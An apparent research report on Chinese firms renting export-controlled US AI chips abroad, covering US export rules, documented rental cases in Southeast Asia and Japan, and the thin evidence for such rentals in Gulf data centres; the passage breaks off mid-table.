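# Chinese companies' remote use of export-controlled US AI chips in Gulf data centres

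## How renting AI chips abroad works and what US export rules restrict

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips that companies use to train and run large artificial intelligence (AI) models. The restrictions applied to the physical chips, so for years US law allowed a company in China to rent the same chips in another country's data centre and use them over the internet. Most of the rentals reporters have documented were in Southeast Asia and Japan. The Gulf matters because the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are now buying these chips in very large numbers, and because a US rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for chips used in data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to China-headquartered companies.

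The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls. BIS said in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the November rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the limits on chip sales by renting through data centres in third countries.

### From contract to trained model

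Cloud rental, or infrastructure as a service, means paying to run one's own programs on someone else's computers over a network. Customers use it for tasks ranging from video games and financial simulations to training advanced AI models (Tan, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

A company in Shanghai that wants to train a model on rented chips abroad first signs a contract with a provider. It might pay by the hour for a small job, but for a large one it reserves a cluster, which is hundreds or thousands of chips linked by a fast internal network so that they can work on one task together. Tan reports that Chinese customers in Southeast Asia are signing such contracts for five to seven years. The provider then opens an account and issues the passwords and cryptographic keys that the customer's engineers use to log in from their own offices.

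Next the engineers upload their data and code. The code defines the model's architecture, the arrangement of mathematical operations that turns an input into an output. Before training, the outputs are close to meaningless. BIS describes training in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule it has since withdrawn but whose technical background still holds. The cluster feeds large quantities of data through the model while an optimisation algorithm evaluates the outputs and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how much each operation counts. A large run can last weeks or months, and the engineers monitor it remotely.

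At the end, the company downloads the weights, which are the trained model. BIS regards them as the valuable part, since others can often find the architecture in published work or reconstruct it. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. The company can then run the model (known as inference) on whatever chips it has at home, or keep renting chips abroad to serve its users. BIS counts both training and inference as infrastructure as a service in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

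The Chinese company sends data and code to the data centre abroad and receives model weights back, while the chips stay where they are. When the seller first shipped the chips to the host country, the US rules on that shipment depended mainly on the country and the company receiving them. The weights do not need a separate licence as an item on the US control list. The 2025 framework created an entry for the weights of the most advanced closed models, but BIS never enforced it and the November 2026 rule deleted it, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

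When a company rents chips, their owner can close its account and has the technical means to observe what it runs, although cloud providers generally say they do not look, partly to protect customers' privacy. Some uses require physical possession of the chip. Tan gives autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions as examples. But a rented chip works as well as an owned one for training frontier models, intelligence analysis and most commercial work.

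### Who stands between the chip and its user

The chip seller is usually Nvidia, whose chips reach buyers inside complete servers. The owner buys the servers and decides who may use them. The data centre operator provides the building, power and cooling. The owner and the operator are often the same company, but under co-location the operator only leases space and utilities to firms that bring their own servers. A cloud reseller buys capacity wholesale from an owner and rents it out under its own name, perhaps without handling any hardware. The customer signs the contract and holds the account. The customer may have an ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership.

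In a hypothetical case, a Singapore-registered firm with a parent company in Hangzhou rents a thousand chips from a reseller in Dubai. The reseller gets them from a neocloud, a smaller cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips. The neocloud keeps its servers in Abu Dhabi, in a data centre run by another company. Each supplier knows its direct customer, but only someone who traces the Singaporean firm's shareholdings would find the Chinese parent.

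Since November 2023, US rules have required exporters to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to any company that has its headquarters in China, or whose ultimate parent does, even if the company itself operates elsewhere. BIS restated this in guidance of 31 May 2026, which Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) summarises. The Singaporean firm in the example would therefore have needed a US licence to buy the thousand chips, but until November 2026 it could rent them without one.

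### What the regulations control, and why

The rules are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. They govern items, which BIS defines in the EAR's glossary as commodities, software or technology. A chip is a commodity, but an hour of computing time is none of the three, which makes the rules hard to apply to renting.

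BIS first restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them in October 2022. It said it was concerned that foreign military and intelligence services would use advanced AI to speed up decisions, planning and logistics, and to run autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. It also expected them to use AI to surveil their own citizens without regard for human rights. By January 2025 BIS had added dangers from the models themselves, chiefly that they could help with offensive cyber operations and with chemical or biological weapons. In its January 2025 document, BIS also cited AI's large benefits in medicine, education and climate research, which is partly why it licenses chip exports instead of banning them everywhere.

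The chips have their own entry on the control list, numbered 3A090. It covers graphics processors (GPUs), the type Nvidia sells, and a range of other designs, and it sorts them mainly by total processing performance, or TPP. BIS set out the formula in full in its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

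MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. AI training consists largely of this calculation. The formula has a 2 because the industry counts each calculation as two operations. Manufacturers' datasheet figures normally include this doubling already. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number that the chip multiplies. Including it lets BIS compare chips that work at different precisions.

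Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800 (989 × 16). Its TPP is the same on 8-bit numbers, which it processes twice as fast. An official quota implies a similar figure. The 2025 framework allotted many countries 790 million TPP, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates with about 50,000 high-end chips, or 15,800 apiece.

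A chip falls into the most strictly controlled class, 3A090.a, if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also qualifies if its performance density, roughly its TPP divided by the area of the silicon, is at least 5.92. The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. Clusters are measured by aggregate TPP, which licence applicants calculate by adding up the TPP of every chip, according to the application instructions as reproduced by CustomsMobile. A thousand H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million. The November 2026 rule applies above 12 million, or about 760 H100s.

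TPP measures only arithmetic speed, so two chips with the same score can differ in how quickly they move data in and out of memory. When BIS relaxed its policy on sales to China in January 2026, it therefore set limits on both TPP and memory bandwidth. BIS now considers applications to export chips from the United States to users in China case by case, subject to a long list of conditions, if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, as Nvidia's H200 does. Chips that exceed either limit still face a presumption of denial. The same presumption applies to the H200 if the buyer is a Chinese company's subsidiary outside China, for instance in the Gulf.

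### The legal terms

Exports, reexports and in-country transfers can all require a licence. BIS, in *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), defines an export as "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", and also counts the release of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country. A reexport, under *§ 734.14 Reexport* (2016), is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another, with a similar clause on technology and source code. A transfer (in-country), under *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016), is a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country.

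Shipping a server from California to Abu Dhabi is an export. Sending it on to Riyadh is a reexport, and selling it to someone else in Abu Dhabi is an in-country transfer. The server remains under US jurisdiction in all three cases. BIS's foreign direct product rule extends that jurisdiction to chips that factories in Taiwan make with US technology.

Renting does not fit easily under export, reexport or in-country transfer. The chips stay in the data centre, while the customer uploads its own code and downloads its own model. In-country transfer comes closest because it requires only a new use or user, not movement. But BIS took the view in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

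Whether a shipment needs a licence depends first on its destination. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, and a country can belong to several. D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Morrison Foerster note that China includes Hong Kong for export-control purposes. Macau is not in D:5, so BIS names it separately each time. D:4 covers countries that raise concerns about missile technology, and D:1 covers those that raise broader national security concerns. Membership of A:5, a favoured group, can cancel the effect of a D listing. For the middle tier of AI chips, for example, the February 2025 version of the control-list entry exempts any D-group country that is also in A:5 or the similar A:6.

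Saudi Arabia and its neighbours have long been in Country Group D:4. The November 2026 rule restored licence requirements for advanced AI chips going to D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries. It also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand by name because of the risk of diversion, in which chips or their use are passed to someone not authorised to have them. By contrast, a BIS rule effective 10 July 2026 moved the UAE to a favoured group and allowed named entities there to receive AI chips without a licence.

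An end-use control applies separately from the country groups. It requires a licence because of what someone will do with the item, so an exporter may need one even where the destination alone would not require it, as BIS explains in its advice to exporters. The remote access rule of November 2026 is an end-use control, so the UAE's favoured status does not by itself exempt a data centre there.

End-use controls usually depend on knowledge, which the EAR define more broadly than everyday speech does. Under the BIS definition, a person knows a fact if they are certain of it or aware that it is highly probable. BIS can infer that awareness from evidence that the person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning the facts. A chip seller that deliberately avoids asking who rents a buyer's machines therefore gains little protection from not knowing. For this reason, BIS guidance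 to exporters begins with "red flags", the abnormal circumstances in a deal that suggest an improper user or destination.

### The main operators in the Gulf

*Nvidia in the Gulf* (Powers, 2026) describes G42 as the technology holding company through which Abu Dhabi runs most of its AI ventures. G42 once had close ties to Chinese technology, but after talks with the US Commerce Department it sold its stakes in Chinese firms and removed Huawei chips from its data centres. Its stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, went to another Abu Dhabi state vehicle. G42 is now a partner of OpenAI, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank in Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt AI cluster.

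Core42, G42's cloud subsidiary, rents computing power to outside customers, so it tends to be the first to face questions about who uses the group's chips.

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, launched Humain in 2025 as the national AI company. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, wants Humain to have 6.6 gigawatts of AI computing capacity by 2034. Under a November 2025 agreement, Humain may buy up to 600,000 Nvidia GPUs over three years, some of them for data centres in the United States.

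US cloud companies also operate in the region, alone and with these local firms. Amazon Web Services has data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, which Iran bombed during its war with the United States and Israel. The company is also developing an AI site near Riyadh with Humain. Microsoft signed a $1.5 billion cloud and AI deal with the UAE in April 2024.

US officials and analysts worry about what this capacity makes possible. About 760 H100s would cross the threshold in the November rule, just over 0.1 per cent of the GPUs that Humain alone may buy, and fewer would be needed with newer, faster chips. An operator of that size could rent a Chinese developer a large cluster with little effect on its total load, and the developer would need only an account and a connection. Tan argues for controls on the grounds that it makes little sense to refuse a company the chip while letting it use the chip's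 computing power. For the Gulf, though, the worry so far rests mostly on the number of chips and the ease of renting them, since there are few reported cases of Chinese companies using Gulf data centres.

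## What Chinese companies have rented abroad, and how much of it in the Gulf

Reporters have described Chinese companies renting, or arranging to rent, restricted Nvidia chips in Malaysia, Indonesia, Japan and Australia, sometimes tens of thousands at a time. For the Gulf, the published evidence found so far is only of talks, with no named customer, operator or contract.

The evidence is uneven, even for the well-known cases. Below, "documented" means that a claim rests on records that reporters or researchers examined, or on a statement by a named party to the deal. "Reported" means that it rests on unnamed sources, and "inferred" means that it only follows from other facts. The rentals were generally lawful at the time.

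### Rentals in Southeast Asia, Japan and Australia

The most detailed case is one of the smaller ones. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that builds AI for finance and health, rents about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Jakarta. The Wall Street Journal broke the story in November 2025, and the details here come from Tom's Hardware's summary, *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a Californian company that assembles servers. Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, then bought 32 racks of 72 chips each from Aivres, 2,304 chips in total, for about $100 million. Aivres had found INF Tech as a customer before Indosat committed to the purchase, and the servers were in place by October 2025.

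INF Tech told the Journal that it does no research with military applications and complies with US export controls. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, did not name the customer but said that American and Chinese companies go through the same regulation. The account of the contract comes from unnamed people, though neither company denied it. Representatives of Fudan University, where INF Tech's founder heads an AI institute, reportedly took part in the negotiations, but only INF Tech signed. Tan judges that a cluster of this size is large enough to fine-tune an existing frontier model but far too small to train a new one.

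The Journal had reported earlier, in June 2025, that four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data, which spared them a conspicuously large upload over a network. According to Asia Times, they rented about 300 Nvidia servers at a Malaysian data centre. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be about 2,400 chips. Malaysia's government began checking the story, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used* (2025).

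Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data-centre company GDS, told Asia Times that Chinese firms cannot import the chips but that "you can export your data to train your model" and then bring the model back. He did not identify any firm that had done this.

Tencent's deal is much larger, and secondary accounts often get its details wrong. The host is Datasection, a Tokyo-based neocloud. According to the Financial Times, as quoted by Wccftech, Datasection had won more than $1.2 billion in contracts from one large customer for "a significant portion" of its 15,000 Blackwell chips. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the customer was Tencent, which dealt with Datasection through a third party.

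Tan is probably wrong about both the model and the number in describing the deal as access to 15,000 B200 chips in Japan's cloud sector. DIGITIMES lists Datasection's purchases as 5,000 B200s and 10,000 of the newer B300s. The B300s, two-thirds of the total, were meant for a cluster in Sydney, not Japan. According to an article on the site of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, Tencent's share is most of the chips, and the term is three years with options to extend.

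The same article reports that Datasection is paying $272 million for the B200s, which are destined for Osaka, and that a three-year contract worth $406 million supports the purchase. If that contract covers all 5,000 chips around the clock, the customer pays about $3.10 per chip per hour. MEXC is a weak source for such figures, so they are best treated as an indication of scale.

Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, has not confirmed that Tencent is the customer. "I don't say yes; I don't say no," he told Barron's, as quoted by Asianet Newsable. It is also unclear how much of the capacity Tencent has been able to use. Datasection warned in April 2026 of delays in Sydney caused by late deliveries of materials and equipment, according to w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions*.

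ByteDance has the largest single cluster in these reports, but in March 2026 it was still mostly a plan. The Journal reported that month that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian provider, to install about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia, or roughly 36,000 B200 chips. Aivres would again supply the servers. The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports* puts the cost of the hardware above $2.5 billion if the plan goes through. Aolani told the Journal that it was then operating with about $100 million in hardware, some 4 per cent of that sum.

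Tom's Hardware reported that Aolani would formally own and run the cluster, and that Nvidia had no objection to the arrangement. According to Reuters' summary of the Journal's story, ByteDance wanted the chips for research and development outside China and to meet its customers' growing demand for AI. An Aolani spokesperson told Reuters that the company was fully compliant. The Decoder reported that ByteDance was also in talks about capacity in Indonesia.

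The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that ByteDance and Alibaba were training their latest large language models in Southeast Asian data centres. The report relied on two people with direct knowledge, and Reuters could not immediately verify it (Tanna, 2025, *Top Chinese Firms Train AI Overseas to Access Nvidia Chips*). The models were Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao, according to *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips* (Tom's Hardware). Operators in Singapore told the Financial Times that Chinese demand had grown since April 2025, when Washington tightened its embargo on the weaker chips Nvidia had designed for China.

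Tom's Hardware also reports that the companies train the base model abroad on Nvidia chips and then run it in China, increasingly on chips from Huawei and other domestic suppliers. Training the base model is the step that most needs a large cluster of the best chips. Private Chinese user data cannot leave the country, so any further training on that data has to happen in China.

The oldest evidence in this group is in some ways the firmest, because it comes from public records. *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud and its rivals* (Baptista, Potkin and Freifeld, August 2024) reported on 50 tender documents from the previous year in which 11 state-linked Chinese bodies sought US chips and AI models through cloud services. According to Data Center Dynamics, Shenzhen University and Fujian Chuanzheng Communications College had used advanced US chips through Amazon Web Services. Zhejiang Lab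 and a national centre for chip-design software had used AI models through Amazon or expressed interest in doing so.

Amazon's cloud business told Reuters that it complies with all applicable US laws, including trade laws. A tender can show that a body wanted a service, and sometimes that it bought one, but it is poor evidence of where the chips were. Tan treats these 11 bodies as users of clouds in third countries, but none of the accounts places them in the Gulf.

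### Megaspeed and Alibaba

The most documented case is Alibaba's business with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Its filings show assets of $33 million in 2023 and $3 billion in 2024. Its revenue rose from zero to $294 million over the same period.

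According to Thairath, Bloomberg estimated from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips by November 2025, or around 136,000 units, more than half of them Blackwells. C4ADS (2026), a report by a Washington research group that traces illicit trade, uses the same $4.6 billion figure and describes a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Swiftdata, another Singapore company, formally owns all of Megaspeed.

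Alibaba does not appear to deal with Megaspeed under its own name. In documents Bloomberg reviewed, the contracting party is a Singaporean shell company. A Cayman Islands entity ultimately owned by Alibaba controls the shell, according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*.

In December 2026 Reuters published an analysis of 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, which AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) carries in full. Megaspeed had recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware (the $16.7 billion in the headline is in Singapore dollars). Some of the largest entries involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, including a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440 Blackwell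 systems. Both amended an existing agreement to supply computing power.

Reuters did not give the number of chips. Both entries work out at about $3.45 million a system, close to the roughly $3.1 million Indosat paid for each 72-chip rack, and Megaspeed advertises a 72-chip Blackwell rack on its website. If the systems were 72-chip racks, the entries cover about 44,000 and 32,000 chips. The entries may overlap, so adding them together could count some chips twice.

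These records are strong evidence that Alibaba's subsidiary ordered and paid for capacity on a very large scale, but much weaker evidence of its use. Reuters found nothing in them that identified the end users or showed whether Chinese firms had logged in remotely. *Alibaba, Megaspeed’s backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts a November 2026 New York Times report that Megaspeed ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba, which co-founded a laboratory with military ties. The laboratory is Zhejiang Lab, one of the bodies in the 2024 tenders. Alibaba called the claims "groundless".

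Some of Megaspeed's chips are also suspected of having gone to China, which would be smuggling rather than rental. US officials noticed that the company had imported more chips than its disclosed data centres seemed able to hold, according to Tom's Hardware. Singapore police have been investigating possible breaches of domestic law since October 2025. On 23 November 2026 Washington blacklisted both Megaspeed and Apex over the possible diversion of chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba says it has never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions. Reuters found no sign in the internal records that hardware had reached China.

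For the Gulf, what matters is where Megaspeed planned to work. The entries that Reuters describes are for Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

### The BIS review and the rush of November 2026

In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, brought out a model called Kimi K3, whose benchmark scores came close to those of OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models. Fortune (2026) reported that many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive, had not expected a Chinese laboratory to come so close for at least another six months. A senior White House official then accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best chips, and of also using such chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand.

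That month a BIS spokesperson confirmed that the agency was formally investigating whether Chinese firms such as Moonshot were getting access to advanced US chips, according to The Information's *Nvidia Shares Are Priced For Everything To Go Wrong*. In August Bloomberg reported more about what appears to be the same investigation. According to The Next Web's summary, BIS's enforcement arm was drawing up one list of countries with black markets that physically move chips into China and another of countries where Chinese firms use chips remotely. The second list was unusual for an enforcement team because remote use was then legal.

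The Next Web gives Thailand and Malaysia as examples of places to rent, but it does not report which countries were on either list, so it is unclear whether any Gulf state was included. The article also goes too far in treating Kimi K3 as proof that Chinese firms can legally access Blackwell chips. The model's strong benchmark scores are a reason to ask where a company trained it, but they do not establish where, and the official's accusation about Thailand is weaker evidence than a contract or a log would be.

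By early November, Chinese AI companies feared that a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, would help the Remote Access Security Act pass the Senate. The bill would let the Commerce Department regulate cloud access. The New York Times reported that US authorities had concluded Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. China denies this, and Reuters could not verify it.

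On 12 November, a week before the remote access rule took effect, Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure chip capacity abroad while they could. The report, carried by AsiaOne as *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), is based on three unnamed sources. They said a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed internally whether to secure overseas chips, and some companies had contacted data-centre operators about reservations. Smaller laboratories were considering approaching large providers in Southeast Asia, the only region Reuters named. It did not report any signed deals.

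Suppliers were also tightening their terms. Nvidia had reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China, which would still have let them earn up to 49 per cent there (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). After the rule, some sellers of Nvidia chips went further and told neoclouds that they would supply nothing if any capacity went to Chinese firms, according to CNBC reporting cited in Stan (2026), *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*. If sellers apply that policy in the Gulf, an operator there would risk its whole supply by accepting even one Chinese customer.

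### What reporters have found in the Gulf

The most specific claim about the region dates from January 2026, when several outlets reported that Chinese companies were looking for Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell, in the Middle East. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia’s Rubin GPU in the cloud* and GovConWire's report both credit the Wall Street Journal, so neither confirms the claim independently.

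*Chinese AI Leaders Now Admit They Can't Surpass US Without Better Chips* (JL, 2026), a posted copy of the Journal's article, says that Chinese companies "have started discussions about renting computing power" in Southeast Asia and the Middle East to get Rubin chips. The Journal cited people involved in the talks but named no company, operator or country, and gave no number of chips. The Tom's Hardware summary is more definite than the article, saying that the companies had "begun negotiating access" to particular Rubin systems.

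The Middle East also includes countries outside the Gulf. Rubin had only just been announced, so any agreement in January would have been for chips that the data centre did not yet have. The report is decent evidence that some Chinese companies considered the region, but not that any of them rented there.

No signed contract between a Chinese company and a Gulf data centre appears in the English-language coverage examined for these cases. That coverage is far from exhaustive. The Arabic and Chinese press, Gulf operators' announcements and Chinese companies' filings could each mention such a contract, and a private one might appear in none of them.

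| Renter | Host and place | Chips | Response of the firms | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indosat, Jakarta | 2,304 Blackwells | INF Tech says it complies with US rules; Indosat did not name the customer | Reported |
| Chinese engineers, employer not identified | Data centre in Malaysia | About 300 servers | None known | Reported |
| Tencent | Datasection, Osaka and Sydney | Most of 15,000 B200s and B300s | Datasection neither confirms nor denies | Reported |
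| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s, mostly planned in March 2026 | Aolani says it complies | Reported |
| Alibaba, through Apex | Megaspeed, Southeast Asia | Entries for 615 and 440 systems | Both companies deny wrongdoing | Orders documented, use reported |
| State-linked bodies | Amazon and other clouds, sites unclear | Not stated | Amazon says it complies | Tenders documented |
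| Moonshot | Unnamed party in Thailand | Not stated | None known | Official's accusation |
| Unnamed companies | Unnamed operators in the Middle East | Rubin, number not stated | None known | Talks reported, contract not reported |

Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have set up their own data centres in the Gulf, according to The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026). An Alibaba data centre in Dubai is therefore not evidence that Alibaba rents Nvidia chips from G42. If such a site held advanced US chips, the legal question would be whether its Chinese owner had a licence to receive them.

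The remaining claims about the Gulf are inferences. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) warns that looser controls on the UAE may make it easier for China to use US chips through Middle Eastern data centres. This is a reasonable forecast, since the chips would be there and Chinese companies have rented them elsewhere, but Just Security cites no case of it happening.

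### Why the Gulf record may be thin

Until recently there was little in the Gulf to rent. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips to G42 and Humain, which Just Security estimated was enough for a 100-megawatt data centre in both the UAE and Saudi Arabia. But only a "first batch" of unstated size had reached G42 before the UAE rule of July 2026. Humain received at least some Blackwells in December 2025, and Saudi government services were reportedly using part of them.

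For comparison, ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 chips in one Malaysian cluster, and Megaspeed had imported around 136,000. A Chinese developer that wanted tens of thousands of Blackwells in early 2026 could hardly have found them at G42 or Humain. Just Security does not count or estimate the chips that American cloud companies had installed in the region for themselves, so the total for the Gulf was higher.

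Deliveries are now picking up. According to *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026), Humain announced in October 2026 that it would install around 27,000 Nvidia GPUs and develop up to 84 megawatts of capacity, starting in the fourth quarter, with larger deployments from mid-2027. Satellite images suggest that construction of Stargate UAE has continued through the war. Because more capacity is coming, the absence of reported rentals so far is a poor guide to whether Chinese companies will rent chips in the Gulf in 2027.

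Licence conditions probably discouraged Chinese customers too. The Commerce Department attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" to the November 2025 approvals, and Just Security says that US licences limited Chinese remote access to data centres in the UAE. An operator waiting for its next shipment had good reason to comply. In Just Security's reading, the July rule removed those limits for the UAE. The remote access rule did not come into force until 19 November, so for about four months a Chinese company could have rented new capacity in the UAE without being subject to either restriction, though it is not known whether any did.

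Amazon's servers in Bahrain and the UAE went offline in early March 2026, after Iran's wartime attacks. They were still offline in July, when the ceasefire collapsed and missiles struck Amazon's sites in Bahrain again. Iran's Revolutionary Guards had also threatened the Stargate UAE campus in a video.

The fighting also slowed new construction by disrupting ports and supply chains. Before the war, developers in the UAE took about 22 months on average to connect a 100-megawatt data centre, slightly less than in the United States. Just Security estimated the effect of a six-month delay, a 10 per cent rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5 per cent of capital spending a year. On those assumptions, which it considers fairly conservative, returns in the UAE would probably fall below those in the United States. The war gave a Chinese developer choosing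 between Malaysia and the Gulf in spring 2026 a clear reason to prefer Malaysia, although nobody has reported a company making that choice for that reason.

Demand from other customers could raise or lower the amount of computing capacity that Gulf data centres offer Chinese companies. American technology companies are considering moving some of their computing abroad, and Saudi Arabia and the UAE hope to attract it, according to AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*. If they succeed, they will have less capacity to spare for Chinese companies. But Just Security reported signs of weakening demand for high-end chips within the Gulf, and an operator with idle servers has more reason to accept a Chinese tenant.

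The record may also be thin partly because of where investigators have looked. Bloomberg used Malaysian and Indonesian customs data to estimate the size of Megaspeed's imports. Reuters used Singapore company filings and Megaspeed's internal records, and C4ADS combined Southeast Asian trade data with Chinese procurement notices. None of their published findings draw on customs or company records from the Gulf, so all three could have missed a rental there made through a local reseller and a foreign shell company.

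## Why US law did not treat renting as exporting until November 2026

The rentals in Malaysia, Indonesia and Japan were lawful because BIS took the position in January 2009, years before anyone rented chips to train large AI models, that renting was not exporting. It kept that position for almost 18 years. During that time it tightened the rules on shipping chips several times but barely changed those on ordinary commercial renting. In the Gulf, the main legal limits on Chinese customers were the conditions BIS wrote into individual export licences.

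### The opinions of 2009 and 2014

In October 2008 a company asked BIS whether the EAR applied to cloud computing and to grid computing, in which customers run programs on a loose group of machines in different places. Customers stored data or ran preset programs on data they supplied. The company said it could not see which application a customer was running.

The Bureau of Industry and Security replied on 13 January 2009 that supplying computing capacity was not subject to the EAR. It reasoned that a provider that only lets a customer use its machines does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the customer.

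The customer receives the results of its calculations, which may cross a border. BIS concluded that the provider was not exporting them. Under the EAR, the exporter is a party in the United States that has the authority to decide to send an item out and gains the main benefit from the deal. The customer gains that benefit when it moves its own results, so on this reasoning a cloud provider is not the exporter of the model weights that a Chinese customer downloads after training.

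BIS added that a provider could be exporting if it gave customers software or technical instructions that were not publicly available. A separate weapons rule also applied to cloud services, even though the services themselves were outside the EAR. It required Americans and American companies to get a licence for any service they knew would directly assist missile work in a D:4 country, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. The Gulf states were in D:4, so an American cloud company would have needed a licence to supply computing that it knew would help a missile programme in Saudi Arabia. But BIS did not require providers to ask about a customer's nationality, and a provider that cannot see what its customers run will seldom know that it is assisting a weapons programme.

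For the Gulf, the most important qualification was that any conditions BIS set on who could use a computer exported from the United States still applied after the owner put it into a cloud. For example, one licence exception barred nationals of Iran, Syria and three other countries from using the exported machines, even over a network. BIS excused clouds that spread work over so many machines that nobody could tell which one a given user was on. A cluster reserved for one customer for several years was unlikely to qualify.

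BIS repeated its reasoning in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), which dealt with software that customers use on a server without downloading it. The customer sends data to the server and gets processed data back, so BIS concluded that "there is no export of software", although there might be an export of technology. Some foreign governments could therefore use certain encryption programs on a US server without a licence, even where the seller would have needed one to send them a copy. DeButts (2014), a lawyer's commentary on the letter, described it as the third BIS opinion on cloud services, completing the guidance on how to serve foreign customers without an export licence.

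These opinions were letters to individual companies, signed by the head of one BIS division, rather than regulations. In the 2009 letter, BIS warned that different facts might lead to different obligations. BIS did not discuss in either letter whether giving a customer sole use of a set of machines might be an in-country transfer, which does not require the machines to move. A five-year lease of a whole cluster is much closer to that definition than the shared services of 2008 were. BIS could probably have revisited the question at any time, but it kept to its reading until the remote access rule. That rule narrows the old position without fully reversing it, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains.

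### The headquarters requirement of 2023

The October 2022 restrictions on advanced chips depended on where the chips were going. A Chinese company could get round them by having a subsidiary buy the chips in a country the rules did not cover, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later cited credible public reports that Chinese companies had done so. BIS responded in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which created the licence requirement based on where a company is headquartered, regardless of where it operates. The rule took effect on 17 November 2023 and covered companies from every D:5 country and Macau.

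BIS also added the Gulf states, as members of D:4, and other countries to the list of places where every buyer needed a licence. After November 2023 a seller therefore needed a licence to send advanced chips to G42 in Abu Dhabi as well as to a Chinese company there. Malaysia and Indonesia were not on the list, so a seller needed a licence to send chips there only if the buyer was headquartered in China.

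None of this applied to renting. The law firm Covington's alert *US Expands October 7 2022 Export Controls Restrictions* (2023) noted that BIS had not restricted infrastructure-as-a-service providers and had only requested public comments on regulating them. Baker McKenzie (2023) added that BIS had asked in particular about cloud access used to develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies adapt to many tasks. The comment period closed on 18 December 2023.

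The table shows how the rules stood at the end of 2023 for a Chinese company that wanted to use advanced US chips.

| Who owns the chips, and where | Licence to deliver the chips? | Licence for the Chinese company to use them? |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese company itself, in Dubai or Riyadh | Yes, because of both the destination and the headquarters | No separate one |
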